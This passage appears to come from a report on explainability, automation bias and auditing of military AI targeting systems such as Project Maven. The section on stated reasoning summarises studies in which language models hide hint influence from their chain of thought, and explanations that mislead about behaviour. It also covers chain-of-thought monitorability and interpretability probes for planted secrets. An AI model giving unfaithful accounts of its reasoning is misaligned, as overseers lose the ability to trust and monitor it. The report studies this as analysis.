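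Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, methods like SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee better than random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in an input. The limit applies to any method that gives each input a score, makes the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and treats each input separately when the model does.

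A hypothetical detector whose only input is vehicle length shows why. It scores a 5-metre vehicle at 20, a 9-metre one at 70, a 10-metre truck at 60 and an 11-metre one at 50. With the 5-metre vehicle as the baseline, the truck's length gets an attribution of +40, which could be misread as meaning that a slightly longer truck would score higher, when it would score lower. The attribution compares the truck with a much shorter vehicle, so it doesn't show how a small change in length would affect the score.

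In symbols, the theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In a test of whether the score falls as the truck gets longer, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and specificity is the chance of finding no fall when there is none. Both are worst cases over all the models the theorem covers, and a coin toss would give 0.5 for each.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

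The theorem doesn't cover linear models, for which most attribution methods work. The three-report calculation is linear when done in log odds, so its equal shares are not a failure of this kind.

### Changing the input and running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. Queries can also test a counterfactual explanation, which is a claim that a particular change to the inputs would have altered the output. One such claim might be that the truck would have stayed off the list if the map had not marked the warehouse as a depot. Anyone with the original inputs and the same version of the model can test this by removing the depot marking and running the model again.

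The method works best when an input is easy to change on its own. Deleting a map label is simple, but removing a roof rack from a photograph means filling in whatever was behind it, and the filled-in area may itself affect the detector's output. A counterfactual can also be true but not very helpful. It can show that the truck's score would have been 50 per cent without the second report, but not that the second report was a copy of the first.

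*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated such experiments for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, had to explain code containing a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts it gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the arithmetic didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. These names had evidently misled the model, because the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts when the software renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

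Each investigation took between 5 and 15 such experiments and cost roughly one or two dollars. The method is therefore promising for reconstruction, provided someone has kept the model and the exact text it received. The researchers rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because many of the written explanations may be partly wrong.

Language models can also propose their own counterfactuals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their decision would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. One prompt style produced smaller edits that better matched the evidence people would point to, but those edits changed the decision less often. An operator would probably have found these less faithful explanations more convincing.

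### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model that summarises intelligence writes that it relied on a report because two other sources confirmed it, this appears to be the explanation an operator needs.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. In earlier tests that Young reviews, the figure was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet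 and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planting a hint in an exam question is also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unacknowledged illogical shortcuts without planting anything, and human checkers confirmed them in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a separate session, the same model flagged a faulty step in all 13 but also raised 40 false alarms, so this is weak evidence that it can recognise its own bad logic.

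Reasoning models usually produce a long working text and then a short answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint only in the working text in 55.4 per cent of these cases, and nowhere in another 11.8 per cent. A display that shows only the short answer would therefore hide most of the acknowledgements, and an investigator would need the working text as well.

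Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a sentence into the model's written reasoning, checking whether the answer changes, and then asking the model why. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses tasks for which a separate program can calculate the right answer. It changes one intermediate value, which should change the answer in a known way, and compares this with a harmless rewording, which should leave the answer unchanged. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) also uses changes with a known target answer. Checking for a specific answer is stricter than checking whether damaged reasoning leads to worse answers, since almost any damage might do that.

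*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests often don't account for random variation between runs. The same model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same input, so a single run proves little. An investigator who asks the model again a month later may therefore get a new explanation with no connection to the original output.

There are more favourable results too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer to predict what it will do in a similar case. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. An observer, itself another language model, then predicts the answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The measure is:

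gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of observers' errors that the explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent is a gain of 25 per cent. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The explanations therefore contained useful information, but most of the observers' errors remained.

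Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, was asked to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose to let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer.

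In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. However, written reasoning can be sufficient to reach an answer without being how the model reached it, just as a student can copy a result and then write a correct proof. The team presents its measure as a complement to tougher tests.

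Written reasoning may also fail to correct a mistake. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four language models judge sources. The models responded to how a source described its methods, but barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. Step-by-step reasoning made no real difference. If a model that summarises intelligence does the same, a well-formatted report with absurd numbers could pass as reliable.

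### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network while it processes an input. At each layer, the network represents the input as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into a small number of active features, each with a short description such as "military vehicles". Newer tools translate activations directly into sentences. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations, and an activation oracle answers questions about them.

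*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal concepts active when a model reasons in writing with those active when it answers directly. The two sets generally overlapped across five language models. But some of the shared concepts influenced the answer without ever appearing in the written reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the three tools could explain behaviour that had arisen naturally. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied, and the result held when the team used other companies' models as the agent.

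The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the input and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. For the truck, such a tool might report that the network represented "roof rack", "rail" and "missile carrier", but the investigator would have to guess which led to which.

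The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide something. A planted secret stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually some detail of the input. The negative result is also limited because the two models were much smaller than the leading ones, and because the agents could read activations but not change them, which ruled out some of the most direct tests of cause and effect.

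There is less evidence from leading models. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for things its models don't put into words, such as a suspicion that they are being tested. Karvonen and colleagues note that the company hedges most of these findings because nobody knows the right answer. They also discuss cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural-language autoencoder to find out why a model had behaved oddly. In one case, a model kept giving a wrong answer even though its reasoning had reached the right one, and the researchers traced this to a training example that had the wrong answer.

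An investigator of a targeting error would hope to find that kind of cause. But Karvonen and colleagues report that another language model could guess the cause in each published case from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools may therefore be most useful for suggesting what to check in the training data.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a sum of points, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Slack and colleagues summarise her objection as being that explanations added afterwards aren't necessarily faithful to the model, and show correlations instead of the original computation. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Rudin also disputes that readable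 models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

Some steps in fused systems, such as the likelihood-ratio formula, are already readable models. A version of the formula that grouped reports by original observation would be more accurate, because it would not count the same observation more than once, and it would also be easier to explain.

Image models are harder to explain because a single pixel means nothing on its own, but designers can make them partly readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network whose structure lets users see a map of how much each patch of an image contributed to the output. These maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights. A patch map shows where the evidence was, but not what the network took it for. Randomising the weights also does not show whether the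 readable network is as accurate as an ordinary one.

Free text presents a similar difficulty. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which then calculates the answer. Anyone can read the program, so the explanation of the final step is faithful by design. But the translation remains opaque, and the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions, such as whether an informant sounds truthful. The claim that making a model explainable always reduces its accuracy is therefore too broad, but for images and free text there may be no readable model good enough to use.

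A sensible compromise would be to keep the detector opaque and make everything after it readable, including the links between records, the thresholds and the final score. That would help an investigator find the stage where an error entered, but it wouldn't always reveal the cause. A readable model would correctly list "depot" as the reason for a high score even if the depot had closed ten years earlier. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose stated reasoning can reflect what they relied on and still be incorrect.

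## Experiments with people: do explanations help users catch wrong outputs?

Even a faithful explanation helps little unless it changes how the operator responds to a wrong output. To test whether explanations do this, researchers give volunteers advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and record how much of it they accept.

### Counting the errors that users reject

The most important figure is the share of wrong outputs that users reject. The share of right outputs they accept also matters, because a user could catch every error by rejecting everything. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* calls accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting right advice disuse.

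Disuse, where operators reject correct outputs, can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

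Overall accuracy can improve while more errors get through, as in this invented example:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 900 | 810 | 855 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 840 | 875 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 70 | 80 |

Users with explanations make 35 more correct decisions, but they also accept 10 more wrong targets. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy would count this as a success.

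### Simulated targeting

For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) built a simple drone-warfare game. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

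In the laboratory, 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. In an online version, 423 participants changed 67.3 per cent of their answers after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people switched 65.1 per cent of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box.

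People's confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed or disagreed at random.

However, participants had nothing to check once the symbols had gone. They had seen them for less than a second and had only their memory as evidence, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They were wrong to think the robot was better, but anyone who believed it had a good reason to defer. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the game doesn't resemble real military procedures, but the participants were in a similar position to an operator who has a score on the screen and no way to test it.

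Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave participants more to look at. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, which also hid more of the aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't comparable with those from the drone game because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant.

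People who got all five practice rounds right changed their answers after an algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it. But these rates combine changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer.

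### Soldiers and intelligence professionals

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and this time they separated right advice from wrong. They analysed only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the correct answer, and only cases where an algorithm contradicted the participant. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the cadets followed 8.3 per cent of the wrong advice and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

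These rates are high partly because hardly anyone changed their mind. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that cadets accepted about one in six pieces of correct advice that contradicted them, and civilians about one in nine. So the cadets followed correct advice roughly twice as often as wrong advice, while the civilians showed no sign that they could tell the two apart.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task itself, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, although the statistical model adjusted for practice scores.

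A larger study used a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, the law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky, summarises the results in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes less readily when software supplied the intelligence than when a human officer did, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

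This seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But someone can trust software less than a fellow officer and still accept too many of its mistakes. The effect of the extra information is also unclear. The abstract describes the participants' evaluations as more thoughtful, but a smaller gap between the approval rates doesn't show whether they rejected more of the wrong targets. Shereshevsky says the study has clear limitations and calls for caution. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would on duty. Disputed press reports describe Israeli officers approving targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds.

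Some evidence suggests that explanations help experts. A monograph from National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent's recommendations were more explainable, though they still engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who didn't consider themselves experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the interface varied how it presented them, even though presentation doesn't affect whether a recommendation is right.

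### Explanations that increase acceptance

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone. Participants worked on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

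Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time and its users only 70, a confident but empty explanation could bring them closer to 90 by persuading them to stop contradicting the system, even when they are right.

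Showing people the model itself can have a similar effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes experiments in which 3,800 people used models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether participants could see how the model worked. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped. Seeing the internals also made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, probably because of information overload.

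This complicates the case for readable models. They remain useful to an investigator with a week to examine a formula, but an operator with 72 seconds may spend that time reading the formula and miss the strange input that should have made them suspicious.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 transparency experiments by Sargent and colleagues. They found that transparency improved error rates, speed and people's awareness of the situation, but that it may also do harm by leading people to rely too much on the model when it is wrong. The table of invented figures shows the same pattern, with better average results hiding an increase in wrong outputs that people accept.

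Bad explanations may also lead people to reject good outputs. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found in *Imperfections of XAI*, an experiment with 136 participants, that imperfect explanations affected both people's reliance on AI and how well the human-AI team performed. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article for the research laboratory of France's data-protection authority, Barot (2024) describes a model that often reached the right diagnosis but misdescribed the medical image in its reasoning. A doctor who spotted the mistake might reject a correct diagnosis.

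### Explanations that users can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the output, which plausibly accounts for why they so often disappoint. An explanation may describe the system's reasoning clearly and even faithfully, yet leave the person unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to do a task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. If checking takes as much effort with the explanation as without it, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. On this view, earlier experiments found no reduction in overreliance because their explanations hadn't made checking any easier.

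In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × value of catching it > cost of checking

Suppose an operator thinks one output in 100 is wrong and, under pressure to clear a queue, treats catching an error as worth 300 minutes of other work. Checking an output is then worthwhile only if it takes three minutes or less, so the operator will accept the output if comparing the original sources takes ten. An explanation makes the check worthwhile if it cuts the time to 30 seconds, but not if it takes ten minutes to follow. A commander can also change the operator's decision by making it clear that a mistaken strike matters more than the queue.

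Designers of fused systems could apply this argument by displaying evidence that an analyst can check. If the truck's score depends on a map, the display could show the date of the depot's map entry next to a recent satellite image, so the analyst could quickly see whether the depot is still there. A chart showing that each report contributed 30 points to the score would give the analyst nothing to check. Barot similarly argues that a user shown only a score would usually have to repeat the inference behind it to propose a better one.

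Checking helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. An analyst might need many hours to find one truck in a day's drone footage, but only seconds to check a frame with a yellow box around it. The box may not make it any easier to decide whether the object on the truck's roof is a launch rail. Fok thinks most tasks fundamentally don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. That seems likely for many intelligence questions, such as whether an informant is lying.

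Some results from military-style tasks are more encouraging. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 150 search missions, with the routes drawn on a map. Earlier experiments by the same researchers found that people used the automation's advice more accurately when displays were more transparent, with a small to medium effect of 0.43 standard deviations. This kind of task should suit explanations because users can compare the two vehicles themselves.

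Fok also distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. An operator who accepts a wrong output fails by the first standard, but accepting it may still have been a sensible strategy if the system had an excellent record and the operator could not check that output. The blame would then lie more with whoever designed the display or set the pace of work.

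### Time pressure, training and displayed confidence

Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which time limits made automation bias more likely. In their own experiment, the harder rounds increased switching by 3 to 4 percentage points. Those rounds shortened the time limit by three seconds and also hid more features, so the effect of the time limit alone is unclear. More time doesn't always help, either. Participants in the drone game had unlimited time to study the image, but they still deferred to random advice because the image no longer showed the answer.

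Designers can also try to make people think before they defer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest showing advice only after a compulsory pause or on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Their own results call for some caution, because participants in the drone game had committed to an answer before the robot gave its view, and most of them abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

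Training can teach people where a system fails even if nobody knows why it fails. Barot describes an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people learned to work with an AI that answered questions about texts. They studied selected examples, including some where the AI was confident and right and some where it was confident and wrong. Afterwards they were better at deciding when to leave a question to the AI. Analysts could study a detector's mistakes in snow or heavy rain in the same way, though someone would have to choose new examples whenever an update changed what the detector got wrong.

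Short courses can help professionals too. In 2024, Groh, a researcher at Northwestern University, tested a 30-minute lesson with US government intelligence analysts, and it improved their ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. That skill helps analysts spot faulty inputs, which is a different problem from judging a system's conclusion.

Users can also learn a system's mistakes by working with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistake after the researchers took the AI away, and the bias even spread to ambiguous images. If the same thing happens to an analyst who has spent months with a detector, her unaided opinion is no longer an independent check on it.

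A system's good record can also make users careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of overreliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a detector's accuracy rose from 90 to 99 per cent, it would make 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, but users might catch a smaller share of them. Even if users caught none, fewer errors would get through than the 70 in the earlier example.

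Statements about a system's reliability affect some people more than others. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The matched civilians' rates differed little between the two conditions, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The researchers had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the description carried no information about accuracy, though paying attention to testing is sensible in general. A vendor's exaggerated claim might therefore influence well-trained soldiers more than it influences the public.

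Accurate figures don't reliably help either. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on face matching, reports that telling users how accurate an algorithm is has had mixed effects in earlier studies. One possible reason is that an average can be a poor guide to a particular case. A face-matching system that is right 98 per cent of the time overall may do much worse with a blurred photograph. A score for the individual case would be more relevant, but Barot warns that a model's own confidence scores aren't always reliable. Double counting can also inflate the score in a fused system.

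### How far the results apply to real operations

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and none of their decisions could hurt anyone. Real operators have more practice and much more to lose, which might make them more careful, but pressure from superiors, quotas and tiredness might make them less so. The studies of cadets and Israeli personnel address only the participants' lack of military background, because those participants also knew that the strikes were simulated.

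The errors are unrealistic too. In designs that randomize whether the advice is right, about half of it is wrong, and an army would presumably withdraw a system that failed so often. In other designs, the AI always contradicts the participant. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI then recommended the other one. Such a design can measure how easily people give way, but not whether they would rely more on an accurate system than on an inaccurate one.

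Most of the tasks also use only one source of data, such as an image. A person who is good at recognising aircraft won't necessarily notice double counting or a false link between records. The aircraft test leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. For example, an analyst might never look for a school beside a depot because nothing on the screen marked one.

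Targeting involves several people, but these experiments usually test one person at a time. If one reviewer rejects 30 per cent of wrong outputs, 70 out of 100 get through. A second reviewer who independently rejects the same share reduces that to 49, but one who simply trusts the first leaves it at 70. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, which could also test what happens when standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

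## Official tests, audits and casualty statistics: what outsiders can check in fielded systems

In experiments with volunteers, researchers decide beforehand which outputs will be wrong, so they can count the errors people accept. Nobody knows in advance which outputs of a fielded system will be wrong, so finding out how often it errs, and why, takes an audit. For military systems, the public has mostly had to rely on a few figures that officials gave to reporters and on casualty counts that outside groups compile.

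### What an audit would need

An auditor would need the exact version of every component, including the detector, the rules for linking records, the thresholds and the display. Maven changes so often that a test of January's version is a poor guide to how the system performs in a strike in June.

The auditor would also need logs of the system's inputs and outputs, what appeared on the operator's screen and what the operator did next. The logs should include the outputs that operators rejected. Without those, the auditor can't tell what share of the system's errors operators catch.

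The auditor also needs test cases with known answers, such as images of trucks that someone later inspected, that the vendor did not use in training. Establishing a low error rate takes many cases. If a system gets 300 out of 300 right, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean ten mistakes an hour at a thousand decisions an hour. The auditor would need another 300 cases to test the system in snow, and another 300 for forest. A fused system also needs tests of the whole chain, with repeated reports, outdated map entries and people with the same name planted among the inputs, because a test of the detector alone would miss the errors these cause.

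With access to the source databases, the auditor could look for outdated or missing entries. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The auditor could check a sample of those outlines against recent satellite images and local records.

Finally, the auditor needs permission to publish. Armies have good reason to withhold some results, since an enemy who knew which camouflage defeats the detector would use it. But they could publish error rates for broad conditions, such as clear weather and snow, without revealing much.

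### Maven's accuracy figures

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays them as test results in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times describes the figures as Pentagon data and adds that Maven's rate falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the number of images, the types of object or the definition of a correct identification.

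That definition matters. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them missile carriers, and "60 per cent" means that the detector finds 60 of the 100. Its usefulness then depends on how many of the other 900 it wrongly flags.

| Share of other vehicles wrongly flagged | False positives | All vehicles flagged | Flagged vehicles that are missile carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 69 | 87% |
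| 20% | 180 | 240 | 25% |

Both detectors find 60 per cent of the missile carriers, but three out of four objects flagged by the second are not missile carriers. If "60 per cent" instead means the share of all labels that are correct, a program that never flagged anything would score 90 per cent here, because only 10 per cent of the objects are missile carriers.

A detector that is worse than a person on each image can still be useful if someone checks its suggestions, because it can scan more images. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly through a set of images, and analysts have time for only a tenth of the set. They will find 84 of the 100 tanks in the images they examine, while a detector that scans everything will find 600 of the 1,000.

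Sources give the 30 per cent figure for different conditions. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, applies it in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. This is hard to reconcile with DeepLearning.AI's summary, which says that Maven's training data came mainly from deserts and that its success rate drops elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The same models had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In most of these accounts, the models did worse on scenes unlike their training images, as one would expect,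 so an average for one region can't be carried over to another.

All these numbers are old by the standards of the field. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reprints the opening scene of Bloomberg's report, describes a program picking out a decommissioned tank at an exercise in 2020. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no error rate, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a newer one. The detectors may well be much better now, but outsiders can't check by how much, or whether the improvement extends to snow and jungle.

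A different system provides one of the few public cases in which an official gave both an error rate and a cause. Military Times recalls that in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said an experimental targeting AI had been right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. An operator who believed the display would have expected about 10 errors in every 100 outputs, but there would have been about 75. Simpson said the system had been trained on the wrong data. He could identify the cause because the Air Force had the correct answers and knew what data the developers had used for training.

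### The 18th Airborne Corps exercises

According to CSIS, the most striking public measure of the system's productivity is the performance of the 20-person targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. Probasco explains that General Michael Kurilla, then the corps commander, judged the developers by how efficient targeting was rather than by whether they met platform milestones. This let them change direction quickly, and they built the system to make targeting more efficient.

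The exercises could also have produced error rates. They begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so the organisers know what every target is. They could have counted how many wrong objects the system proposed, how many of those the analysts removed, and at which stage the rest got through. If they did, Probasco doesn't report the results. She does report that developers worked to fix the algorithm that had done worse when the weather changed. This small investigation of an error succeeded because the people who saw the fault were in regular contact with the people who could retrain the model.

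The claim has also grown as others have repeated it. Probasco wrote that the small team had matched the 2003 cell. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the agency that ran Maven's image analysis, said the team had exceeded it. Probasco described a thousand decisions an hour as a vision, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also treats it as a possibility, but in Airwars' account Whitworth presented it as something Maven could already do. That may have become true in the meantime, but no published test shows whether it has.

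### What the Army and the vendors can see

An army may be unable to audit software it uses. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype connects soldiers, sensors and commanders through shared data and applications. The defence company Anduril leads the development team, which includes Palantir. In a September 2025 memo, which Reuters and Breaking Defense reported in October, an Army technology official called the platform a "black box" and recommended treating it as very high risk. The official wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure.

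The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the review had helped find and reduce security weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies may be fair, since prototypes are meant to reveal faults. The memo concerned cybersecurity, so it isn't evidence that the platform produced wrong targets. But anyone investigating a wrong target would need the same records of who saw what and what they did with it, and the Army didn't have them at that point.

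The company that makes a model may know even less about how it is used. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, the company went to court, where the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude models during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a declaration that the company had no such ability. He said Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude on classified networks, and could not update the model there without approval from the government and its cloud provider.

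Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying its access was limited, because limited access would weaken the government's case. But its description fits what Palantir's Louis Mosley said about customers having full control. If the description is accurate, Anthropic can test its own copy of a model but can't retrieve the text that Claude received about a particular truck. An investigator could learn from Anthropic how the model tends to fail, but would have to get the rest, including that text, from the government.

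### Official auditors and testers

Government auditors have examined the programmes around Maven more than Maven's errors. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, in which Maven now plays a central part. According to a CSIS summary, the GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the plan and wasn't tracking progress towards specific goals. It also found restrictive data rules, duplicated work, and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". The last finding is relevant to errors because one service may discover that a detector fails in snow and another may never hear of it.

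A 2022 evaluation of Project Maven by the Pentagon's inspector general covered how officials monitored and managed the contracts. Officials can manage a contract properly even if the detector being developed makes errors, such as mistaking roof racks for launch rails.

The Pentagon's office for operational testing, which reports to Congress on whether systems work under realistic conditions, is the body best placed to publish error rates. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, saying this would remove duplication and save money. Perhaps the services' own testers can take over some of the work, but they answer to the organisations that want the systems. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. That may bring more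 formal testing, which the smaller office would have to oversee.

### Strikes with no record of the software

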